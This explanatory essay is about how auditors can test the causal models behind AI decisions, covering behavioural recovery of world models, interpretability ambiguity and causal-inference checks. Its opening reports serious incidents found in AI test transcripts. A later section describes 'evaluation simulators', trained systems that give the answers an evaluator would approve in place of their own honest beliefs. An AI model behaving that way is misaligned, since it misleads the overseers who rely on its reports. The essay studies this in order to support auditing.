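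Anthropic had found the three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts. Someone who read 10,000 of those at random would have had about a 20% chance of finding any of the three. The company used an automated search instead, but it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which staff discovered only in August while preparing material for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. It has also agreed to let METR investigate independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

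The belief that the test was cut off from the internet was false, and it could have been tested. Trying to load a public web page from the test machine would probably have revealed the connection. An auditor who asks a developer to list the assumptions behind a causal graph has as much reason to ask for the assumptions behind test results, and to check the ones that are easy to check.

### Recovering a causal model from behaviour

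If a system makes good decisions under many different conditions, its decisions might reveal the causal model behind them, in which case the developer would not need to disclose it. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that this is possible in principle. They measure decision quality by regret, the gap between a system's average payoff and the best achievable one. Their method is to change the conditions gradually and look for the point where the system changes its decision.

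In a simplified example, a system predicts whether patients on a ward will catch an infection, scoring 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. It has a description of the ward but no information about individual patients. The auditor wants to know what the system's decisions imply about the effect of a preventive drug. The share of patients who would be infected if everyone took the drug is q.

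The auditor describes a ward where a lottery decides what happens to each patient. With probability λ the patient takes the drug, and otherwise the patient meets a source of infection that nobody escapes. The overall chance of infection is

λq + (1 − λ)

The best policy is to predict infection when this chance is above one half and no infection when it is below. With λ at 0, infection is certain. As the auditor raises λ, the chance falls, and an optimal system changes its prediction when λq + (1 − λ) = 0.5, so q = 1 − 1/(2λ). If the prediction changes at λ = 0.625, the infection rate with the drug, q, is 0.2. The auditor then repeats the test with a lottery where λ is the chance of going without the drug. If the prediction now changes at λ = 0.833, the infection rate without the drug is 0.4. The auditor has therefore learned, without seeing inside the system, that the drug halves the infection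 rate.

Suppose the system is good but not perfect, with a regret of at most δ. On a ward where the chance of infection is P, the wrong prediction has an average regret of |2P − 1|, so the system may switch its prediction at any P within δ/2 of one half. The auditor's estimate of q can then be wrong by up to δ/(2λ).

| Largest regret | Infection rate with the drug | Infection rate without it | Reduction due to the drug |
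|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 0.02 | 18.4% to 21.6% | 38.8% to 41.2% | 17.2 to 22.8 points |
| 0.1 | 12% to 28% | 34% to 46% | 6 to 34 points |
| 0.2 | 4% to 36% | 28% to 52% | −8 to 48 points |

The possible error grows in proportion to the regret, and in the last row the auditor can no longer tell whether the drug helps.

Richens and Everitt's first theorem shows that, for almost every problem of this type, the optimal decisions under all such lotteries determine the whole causal graph of the variables that influence the payoff, along with their probabilities. This includes variables that the system never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that makes payoffs more spread out without changing their average. The second theorem allows for regret. If the regret is small, the auditor can recover an approximate model whose errors grow linearly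 with regret, though weak arrows may be missing. The third shows the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. Richens and Everitt also used the method to recover causal models from simulated decisions in randomly generated environments.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observations alone cannot determine the effects of interventions. The evidence here is good decisions under a great many interventions, so it already contains the causal information.

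The theorems apply only under strict conditions. The auditor must know what payoff the system pursues. The system must have information about what has changed, and make good decisions under every mixture of interventions that fix, shift or swap the values of any relevant variable. Its decisions must not affect the environment. A prediction of infection meets this last condition, but the hospital's recommendations do not, because treatment affects recovery.

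An auditor may also find it hard to verify the premise that regret is low. To know that the system predicts well on a ward where everyone takes the drug, the auditor has to know what happens to patients on such a ward, and finding out may require the trial that the hospital has not run. Without that knowledge, the points at which the system's decision changes show only the drug effect that its decisions imply, which may be wrong. That estimate can still be useful, because a doctor can judge whether a drug is likely to halve the infection rate, and the auditor can compare the figure with the developer's graph.

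Later work removed the condition that decisions leave the environment alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act repeatedly and change their surroundings as they go. They offer the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot pursue together. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to repair a machine or else find an engineer, and a competent robot picks the option more likely to succeed. By varying the options, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If the agent handles goals with up to n steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the estimate is at most

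√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With 51 steps and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for a transition that happens half the time. For one that happens 1% of the time, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the observer cannot rule out that the agent ignores the transition. Richens and colleagues point out that imperfect agents need not learn about rare transitions, so an auditor looking for rare failures this way faces much the same difficulty as one who tests at random.

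The new result also requires that the environment have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent see the environment's state completely. The last condition excludes cases with a hidden common cause, which was the hospital auditor's original worry. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate results. The hospital's system, which makes one recommendation per patient, is more like such an agent than like the robot.

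### Predicting decisions in new conditions

An auditor usually has records of a system's behaviour from one environment, not from every possible intervention. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far such records can predict the system's decisions in other environments. They assume that the system chooses whichever decision is best according to its world model, and that this model is right about the effects of the system's decisions in the recorded environment.

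Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. It has an exact model of how both work in its current patients. The hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the existing records perfectly but make different predictions for the new patients.

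| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery on treatment 0, with the second drug | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery on treatment 1, with the second drug | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will choose treatment 1, and a system with the second will choose treatment 0. Nothing in the records shows which model the system has.

The records do narrow the possibilities a little. Out of every ten patients, four already have the blood pressure that the second drug produces. All four recover on treatment 1, and two recover on treatment 0. The second drug changes nothing for these four, so treatment 1 keeps its lead of two recoveries. For the other six, the records don't show what would happen at the new blood pressure. All six might recover on treatment 1 and none on treatment 0, or the reverse. Treatment 1's overall lead is therefore between 2 − 6 = −4 and 2 + 6 = 8 recoveries in every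 ten patients. Per patient, these are the bounds of −0.4 and 0.8 that Bellot and colleagues derive, and no analysis of the same records can narrow them without further assumptions.

Predictions improve when the new conditions are already common in the records. Suppose nine patients in every ten had the right blood pressure, and treatment 1 led treatment 0 by two recoveries among those nine. Its overall lead would then be between one and three recoveries per ten patients, and the auditor could be sure the system would not choose treatment 0.

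Predictions get worse as the auditor knows less. If the system's probabilities for its current patients may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the lead of treatment 1 could be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.88. If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the range is −1 to 1, so the records rule out nothing. The auditor can also learn very little from the records about whether the system's model treats people fairly. Bellot and colleagues define fairness by asking whether a person would have done equally well as a member of another group, and they show that any behaviour is compatible with a perfectly fair model.

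The auditor can submit a file for a patient on the second drug and read the recommendation. This often works for software like the hospital's, and the auditor then doesn't need the bounds. The bounds matter when nobody can simulate the new conditions convincingly, or when nobody foresaw them.

### What a disclosed model could add

Bellot and colleagues show that causal knowledge makes behaviour easier to predict. If some recorded variable accounts for every hidden influence shared by blood pressure and recovery, the bounds on the system's behaviour become strictly tighter. If the developer disclosed the system's complete world model, the auditor could work out which treatment the system would choose for patients on the second drug, instead of only narrowing the possibilities.

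Disclosure can also reduce the number of tests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that testers cannot cover every possible input and have to guess which ones matter. A form with 30 yes-or-no entries allows more than a billion different patient files. If the disclosed model implies that only five of the entries affect recovery or the benefit of treatment, a system that recommends whatever its model rates best should give the same advice to any two patients who match on those five, which leaves 32 cases to examine. To check that the other 25 entries make no difference, the auditor can take 3,000 files at random, scramble those entries, and resubmit the files. If no recommendation changes, the auditor can estimate by the rule of three that such scrambling alters the advice in at most about one file in 1,000, though the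 test could still miss a rarer trigger.

The greater benefit of exposing a causal graph may be better-targeted tests. Casper and colleagues argue that documents, code and data from the developer help auditors design more targeted evaluations, and a causal graph can do the same. A pharmacist who reads the hospital's graph might notice that it shows two drugs as independent, although one slows the body's removal of the other. Random testing needs about 300,000 files for a 95% chance of including one with both drugs, but the pharmacist can write such a file in a minute. Even if the system fails on only half of such files, five of them give a 97% chance of seeing a failure.

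An auditor can learn little about the overall failure rate from aimed tests, because the rule of three assumes random files, and a hundred files about one pair of drugs are not a random sample. Tests built around the graph will also miss whatever its developer overlooked, such as frailty, so an auditor should keep some random tests and some written by people who have not seen the graph. Part of the test should also stay secret because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the questions can correct the system's answers to them without repairing the underlying fault.

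A disclosed model can also make predictions about untested conditions, and these can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the medical system's developer discloses the first of the two models above, which predicts that 20% of patients on the second drug will recover with treatment 0 and 80% with treatment 1. The hospital can try each treatment on 20 such patients before it relies on the system. With treatment 0, the disclosed model predicts about four recoveries and its rival about 16, so even this small trial would almost certainly distinguish them. A result near 16 would refute the disclosed model before the system had advised anyone on the second drug. A result near four would not prove it right, since other models could make the same prediction. A thousand error-free tests on the earlier patients would not have given the hospital a prediction to check, or shown that it needed to test patients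 on the second drug.

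## Checking that the disclosed model is the one the system uses

An auditor learns little from tests built around a causal graph if the software never uses the graph. The way to check whether it does depends on where the disclosed model came from. Some software computes its decisions from a stored causal model, which the developer only has to print out. If a neural network makes the decisions, researchers may afterwards fit a simpler causal model to its workings. A system that produces language can also state a causal model in words when asked.

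### A model the software computes with

Suppose the hospital's software stores two recovery rates for each level of severity, one with treatment and one without. For moderately ill patients, the rates are 75% and 60%. The software recommends treatment when the rate with treatment is at least 10 percentage points higher, and the developer says nothing else affects the recommendation.

To check that the system uses the disclosed model, the auditor changes one quantity in the stored model, works out which decision should follow, and runs the software. The mismatch rate is the share of the software's decisions that differ from the expected ones. In this example, the auditor runs the files of 200 randomly chosen moderately ill patients through the software, first with the original model and then after each of three edits.

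| Edit to the stored model | Benefit of treatment | Decision that should follow | Mismatches in 200 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points | Treat | 0 |
| Untreated recovery raised to 63% | 12 points | Treat | 0 |
| Untreated recovery raised to 70% | 5 points | Do not treat | 30 |
| Treated recovery lowered to 65% | 5 points | Do not treat | 30 |

The mismatch rate over all 800 runs is 7.5%, but this understates the problem, because software that ignored the stored rates and always recommended treatment would also pass the first 400 runs. Only the edits that should reverse the decision can expose such software, and the mismatch rate on those is 15%. The small edit is still useful because it would catch software that changed its advice whenever anyone edited the model.

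The auditor then looks at the 30 files and finds that the same patients failed both times and all are over 80. When the auditor changes their age to 60 and repeats the edits, the mismatches disappear. Some rule in the software recommends treatment for moderately ill patients over 80 regardless of the stored rates. Ordinary testing of these files would have missed the rule, because it gives the same advice as the unedited model. A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation, such as a documented safety override or a mistake in the auditor's arithmetic, so each one is worth tracing to its cause.

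If none of the 200 files had produced a mismatch, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the mismatch rate at 1.5% for this kind of edit on this kind of patient. An auditor who can submit files but cannot edit the stored rates has a weaker test. The auditor can change a patient's severity from moderate to mild and check whether the advice changes as the model implies, but a neural network trained only to reproduce the old recommendations would also pass.

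Researchers run much the same test on concept-based models, neural networks that pass their predictions through named features, or concepts. One part of the network might score an X-ray for features such as bone spurs, and a second part might compute the diagnosis from those scores. Anyone can overwrite a score and see whether the diagnosis responds as an expert would expect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls this an operational test of whether the model uses its concepts correctly.

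The named scores can carry more than their names suggest. A score of 0.91 and a score of 0.94 both mean that bone spurs are probably present, but the network may have learned to use the difference to pass on something else about the image. Write C for whether the spurs are really there, Ĉ for the network's score, and Y for the correct diagnosis. This kind of leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

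where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the score is more informative about the diagnosis than the presence of bone spurs could be. Some designs also include an open bypass, which lets the second part of the network draw on the image directly.

Overwriting a score with its true value destroys any other information the score carried. If supplying correct values makes the predictions worse, the network must have been relying on that extra information, as *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), poor results after such corrections always indicate leakage, but good results do not rule it out. Similarly, if the hospital's auditor finds a mismatch with no innocent explanation, something outside the disclosed model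 affects the decision, but finding no mismatches may only mean that the auditor chose the wrong edits.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless and even necessary, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A network that classifies animals from a list without "scales" will recognise reptiles poorly unless that information reaches it another way. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training networks to stay accurate when someone supplies all the concepts, instead of trying to eliminate leakage. This is a good argument about accuracy, but an auditor also wants to know what the decisions depend on. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that users cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions. An auditor who knows that information bypasses the concepts can still test what that information is.

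All of this assumes the auditor has the same program as the hospital. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that customers of a cloud service have no guarantee that the intended model produced a response. Existing cryptographic proofs can provide this guarantee, but they take hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of parameters. Anchuri and colleagues instead have the provider commit to a record of the whole computation and then reveal a few randomly chosen parts of it. This takes milliseconds, though it relies on different models leaving distinguishable records. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how a lender could prove to an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model, without revealing the model. Such a proof establishes which program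 ran, but the auditor still has to edit and run that program to check whether the developer's causal graph describes it.

### A model that researchers fit to a neural network

A neural network typically stores numerical weights rather than recovery rates that someone could edit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm the weights implement and the neurons that perform each step. A developer could disclose the result as the causal model behind the system's decisions. Researchers support such a model by intervening on the network itself, which seems more rigorous than anything the hospital can do with its patients.

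Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could search through every possible explanation. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first answer is yes and the second is no. Researchers who suspect that a network uses this algorithm look for neurons that might encode the second answer. They run the network on the inputs 1 and 1, but replace the activity of those neurons with their activity from a run on 1 and 0. In the algorithm, this swap would change the second answer from yes to no, and the output from 0 to 1. If the network's output matches the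 algorithm's prediction in every such swap, the algorithm gets a perfect score.

Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the network, and both got perfect scores. They found 159 ways in total to match the algorithms' steps to neurons. They also worked in the other direction, first looking for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

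The hospital's models A and B both remained possible because nobody had run an experiment. Méloux and colleagues could run any experiment they liked, but they still could not rule out the explanations. The tests check whether the network matches the algorithm under some interpretation of its neurons, and even a tiny network can be interpreted in many ways.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

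These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) later reported some of the same ambiguity in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although the different circuits carried out the same function. That is less troubling for an auditor than two circuits that carry out different algorithms.

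In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied how language models answer questions that take two steps, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz copied the activity of 12 selected neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. In most cases this made the model prefer the halfway answer, Simba, while copying 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For some of the questions where the full group switched the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it alone. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. A developer who presented one of these subsets as the place where the model takes the second step would be leaving out another that also switches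 the answer on its own.

In another of Yavuz's experiments, a standard check misleadingly suggested that 12 selected neurons held knowledge about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer on capital questions by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But the answers barely changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, because these neurons had been supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question. An auditor who sees the effect of switching neurons off should therefore also ask for the effect of swapping in their values from other cases.

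Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it predicts what the network does and helps people control it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends a related position, that for a single, precisely delimited behaviour it is hard to see what more anyone could demand than a causal match of this kind. The pragmatic view is convincing for XOR, because a correct explanation gets all four possible inputs right. But the hospital's auditor cares about patients unlike those in the tests, and two explanations that agree on the tested files can disagree about new ones. The ambiguity can also affect control. If the auditor asks the developer to remove the influence of age, disabling one circuit may leave another that has the same effect.

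Choosing the simplest explanation does not always work, because two explanations can be equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other. More evidence may help in some cases. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare the internal activity of whole families of networks. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. They then built 100 networks from each program, all at least 96% accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between sorting and counting networks averaged 0.01, compared with 0.43 among the sorting methods. An auditor could in principle build networks that follow the disclosed algorithm and compare them with the developer's,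 but would first need to know how to write the algorithm as a network.

If prediction is the standard, an auditor can measure it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviours of language models and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts to describe a short piece of code that produces random numbers. When the researchers renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which leaves the calculation unchanged, the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

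Karvonen and colleagues then gave another language model the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also consult one of three interpretability tools that describe a network's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a model to hide some unusual behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded methods that intervene on the network, since these could come close to running the edit instead of predicting its result. Still, their finding is a reason not to accept a description of a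 network's internals as its causal model without checking what it can be used to predict.

### Scores in place of assumptions

A developer who fits a causal model to a network will probably present a score with it, such as the share of swaps that had the predicted result. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers often treat such scores as proof of a causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires. For instance, researchers who copy activity into a network assume that doing so does not activate a normally dormant pathway. If it does, the output may change as predicted even though the network never works that way by itself. A high score cannot rule this out, because the dormant pathway's effects count towards the score.

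Lin and Liu examined ten papers on mechanistic interpretability, including several of the best known. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them in passing. Five papers used a validation score in place of such assumptions, and another three did so in part. The other two kept the scores and assumptions separate, and both were about how the usual tests can fail. In one of them, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that changing a network's activity along the direction thought to represent a feature had the expected effect, but that changing it along a different direction could have the same effect.

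The sample was small, Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. They then surveyed 30 papers, using two coders who worked independently. Again, neither coder found a section on identification assumptions. The coders judged that a score had replaced the assumptions in 19 papers if disagreements were settled in the papers' favour, and in 26 if they were settled against them.

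The larger survey adds less than its size suggests. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, so they would have missed any relevant section in the main text. They also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether a score had replaced them. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that the papers are unclear, but vague coding rules would have the same effect. The finding about full papers therefore rests on the original ten. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe its standards as still evolving.

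Lin and Liu want researchers to state their assumptions along with their scores. An auditor can already ask a developer which other algorithms it tried on the network and how they scored. If the developer tried only one algorithm, a perfect score is weak evidence that the network uses it, since both algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tried on the XOR network scored perfectly.

### A model the system states in words

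When asked why it recommended a treatment, a hospital assistant built on a language model might reply that the patient was severely ill and that treatment helps such patients most. Part of this reply is about the assistant's own decision, and the auditor can test that part by lowering the severity in the file and running the case again, as with the stored model.

For a longer explanation, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a two-phase test. A person first predicts the system's answer to a changed question after seeing only the original question and answer, then predicts again after reading the explanation. Suppose an auditor correctly predicts the assistant's advice on 70 of 100 edited files without its explanations and on 85 with them. The explanations account for 15 of the correct predictions, and the auditor could have made the other 70 from general medical knowledge.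 Without the first phase, an explanation that only repeated common sense would look very accurate.

Evidence on the reliability of models' written reasoning is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of themselves help observers predict what the models will do, but Karvonen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use.

The rest of the assistant's reply concerns patients, and the auditor cannot test it by editing files. For example, the auditor might ask whether doctors chose patients by how frail they looked, which nobody recorded. The assistant may have picked up signs of this from thousands of doctors' notes, so its answer could be valuable. But the auditor cannot look up the truth and has to rely on the assistant to report what its world model contains.

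Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, examine whether training can guarantee honest answers. They call an answer honest if the system's own model of the world gives it the highest probability. Developers usually cannot see that model, so they can only reward answers that an evaluator judges correct. A system could earn the same rewards as an honest one by predicting the evaluator's judgement. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator.

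One of their examples is a system that learns to classify code as correct or incorrect, with a human engineer as the evaluator. Suppose the engineer judges all 10,000 training examples correctly. The system later checks 1,000 harder pieces of code, 50 of which contain bugs that it can detect but the engineer would miss.

| | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 10,000 training examples | 10,000 | 10,000 |
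| Right answers on the 1,000 harder examples | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harder answers the engineer would mark as right | 950 | 1,000 |

Training does not distinguish the two systems. They differ only on the 50 bugs the engineer would miss, which are the ones where the engineer most needs help. If the engineer also marks the harder examples, the evaluation simulator gets the better grade.

The theorem generalizes this. It assumes that training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess, and that this guess is right throughout training but wrong in some situation outside it. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that answer optimally in training, so it might produce any of them. Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. Friedl and colleagues prove this by defining two goals, one that rewards the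 most probable answer and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Because the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same answers are optimal for both goals. A system that pursues the second goal therefore answers optimally throughout training, but gives the evaluator's wrong answer in the situation where the evaluator is mistaken.

The theorem shows that training may go wrong but does not give a probability. A stronger companion result shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the system can learn, every system that answers optimally will be dishonest, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward than avoiding them. This result requires the same strict conditions as Richens and Everitt's theorems, including that the system's decisions do not affect its environment. Mistakes without any pattern do less harm, since the system may still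 earn the most reward by giving its own best guess.

The theorem does not rule out training methods that favour honest systems over equally capable simulators. Such a method might examine a network's internals as well as its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. The developer would then need to know which internal activity represents the system's view of the patient and which represents its prediction of the evaluator. This would raise the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found.

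Friedl and colleagues consider only questions about the values of variables, such as whether a piece of code is correct or whether the sun was shining. Their theorem does not cover requests for a causal graph, which are questions about what affects what. The same worry seems reasonable for graphs, because a system trained to produce graphs that experts approve of might do so whether or not they match its own model, but their paper does not prove this. They also assume that the system and its developers share a vocabulary, so that every question refers to a variable in the system's own model. If nothing in the assistant's model corresponds to what doctors mean by "frail", it is unclear what an honest answer to the auditor's question would be.

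An honest answer can also be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen make a mistake, the referee passes it on in good faith. Similarly, if the records an assistant learned from gave no sign of an unrecorded influence on the doctors, it might honestly but wrongly report that there was none.

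## Testing the assumptions that leave traces in data

Even if the software uses the disclosed causal graph, the graph may be wrong about patients. To look for errors, an auditor can list the developer's assumptions and check which ones the available records could contradict. For each of the others, the auditor can only calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion.

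The auditor has nothing to test in the hospital's original graph, because an arrow joins every pair of its three variables. Suppose the records also show which doctor was on duty, and the developer adds the doctor to the graph. The developer draws an arrow from doctor to treatment, since some doctors treat more readily than others, but no arrow between doctor and severity or between doctor and recovery.

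### Independences implied by missing arrows

Spirtes and Zhang (2014) define d-separation, a rule for finding the independences that a graph implies, in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*. Two variables can be associated only if an open path connects them, whichever way its arrows point. Holding a variable on the path fixed closes the path, unless two of the path's arrows point into that variable. In that case the path starts out closed, and holding the variable fixed opens it. For example, doctor and severity both have arrows into treatment. They are unrelated among patients as a whole but related among treated patients, because a patient whom a reluctant doctor chose to treat was probably very ill.

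The rule gives two testable implications when applied to the four variables. First, every doctor should see the same mix of severity. Second, patients with the same severity and treatment should recover at the same rate, whichever doctor they saw.

| Assumption | Pattern the records must show |
|---|---|
| The duty roster has nothing to do with how ill patients are | Each doctor sees the same mix of severity |
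| The doctor affects recovery only through the treatment, and no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and recovery | Equal recovery rates for all doctors, at the same severity and treatment |
| Severity influences treatment, not the reverse | None, though the times of the entries may settle it |
| One patient's treatment does not affect another's recovery | None |

The records can now contradict the claim that nothing unrecorded affects both treatment and recovery. Suppose half of the moderately ill patients are frail but nobody records this. A keen doctor treats all moderately ill patients, and a reluctant one treats only the frail. With treatment, 40% of frail patients and 80% of the others recover. Among the moderately ill patients they treat, 60% of the keen doctor's recover and 40% of the reluctant doctor's. The graph implies equal rates, so observing this difference in enough patients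 would refute it.

The auditor can conclude from the failed test that the graph is wrong about how doctor and recovery are connected, but not what the error is. Even if frailty played no part, the same difference would appear if the keen doctor also ordered useful tests, or if the reluctant doctor worked at night, when fewer nurses were on duty. Each explanation requires a different correction. To choose between them, the auditor has to look outside these four columns, for instance at test orders or shift times.

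### An inequality that can refute an instrument

If frailty does affect both treatment and recovery, the developer can no longer rely on the simple formula but might use the doctor as an instrumental variable. This requires that the doctor affect recovery only through the treatment, and that the doctors see similar patients, including in ways nobody recorded. Pearl showed in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (1995) that data can sometimes test these assumptions, which economists had long thought untestable.

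Write Z for the doctor, X for treatment and Y for recovery, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the doctor is a valid instrument, then for both values of x

max P(X = x, Y = 0 | Z = z) + max P(X = x, Y = 1 | Z = z) ≤ 1

where each "max" picks the doctor with the largest share. The table gives an example that violates this inequality.

| Share of the doctor's patients | Reluctant doctor | Keen doctor |
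|---|---|---|
| Treated and recovered | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Treated, not recovered | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Untreated and recovered | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Untreated, not recovered | 0.20 | 0.05 |

For treated patients, the two largest shares are 0.45 and 0.70, which add up to 1.15, an impossible total with a valid instrument. The reluctant doctor's results mean that at least 45% of patients would not recover if treated, and the keen doctor's mean that at least 70% would. If both doctors see the same kinds of patients and affect recovery only through the treatment, both percentages apply to the same population. They then cannot add up to more than 100%, because the same patient cannot be in both groups.

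This test narrows down the fault better than the test of independence because the inequality allows for any hidden cause of both treatment and recovery, so frailty alone cannot explain a violation. Pearl points out that if a lottery had assigned patients to doctors, the only remaining explanation would be a direct effect of the doctor on recovery.

But the test detects only gross violations. In the frailty example, the largest shares among treated patients are 0.40 and 0.60, which add up to 1, so the inequality holds. It would also hold if the keen doctor's extra tests had produced those figures. According to *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs* (2012), the inequality detects every violation the data can reveal when all three variables are yes-or-no, but not when the instrument has three values. With continuous, normally distributed variables, the data cannot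 test the instrument's validity. Pearl shows that for any correlations among such variables, some model with a valid instrument fits, as long as the instrument is correlated with the treatment. The earlier example of drug doses and recovery scores can be of this kind, which is why the auditor there had to supply a figure for the effect of the extra tests.

The test becomes stricter if we also assume that the keen doctor would treat everyone the reluctant doctor would treat. Any patient who didn't recover after the reluctant doctor's treatment would then also not have recovered under the keen doctor, so the share of patients treated without success cannot be lower for the keen doctor. Shares of 0.25 for the reluctant doctor and 0.15 for the keen one would count against the model even if the original inequality held, but they could also mean that the extra assumption is false.

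### Effects where none should exist

A negative control is a comparison in which the treatment cannot have had an effect, so any apparent effect must come from bias. A well-known example involves influenza vaccine. Many studies had found that vaccinated older people were much less likely to die during influenza season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years and made the same comparison before and after each season. In the table, a value of 1 would mean that vaccinated and unvaccinated people had equal risks.

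| Period | Relative risk of death | Relative risk of hospitalisation for pneumonia or influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Before influenza season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During influenza season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After influenza season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Before much influenza was circulating, the vaccine already appeared to prevent 61% of deaths, probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses did not remove this bias and made the vaccine look even more effective. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, a study of about 140,000 people in Manitoba, also found the strongest apparent protection before the influenza season, and adjustment again made the vaccine look more effective.

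Some researchers disputed this reading. One suggestion, reported in the review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, was that influenza already circulates in the months before the season. If that were the explanation, the apparent protection should have been weaker before the season than during it, but it was stronger. The review also describes a study that applied an instrumental variable to the same kind of records and found no effect outside the season. According to the medical news outlet MDedge, a 2008 study led by Michael Jackson found that vaccinated people had a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the season, and that this difference essentially vanished once the researchers controlled for frailty and illness.

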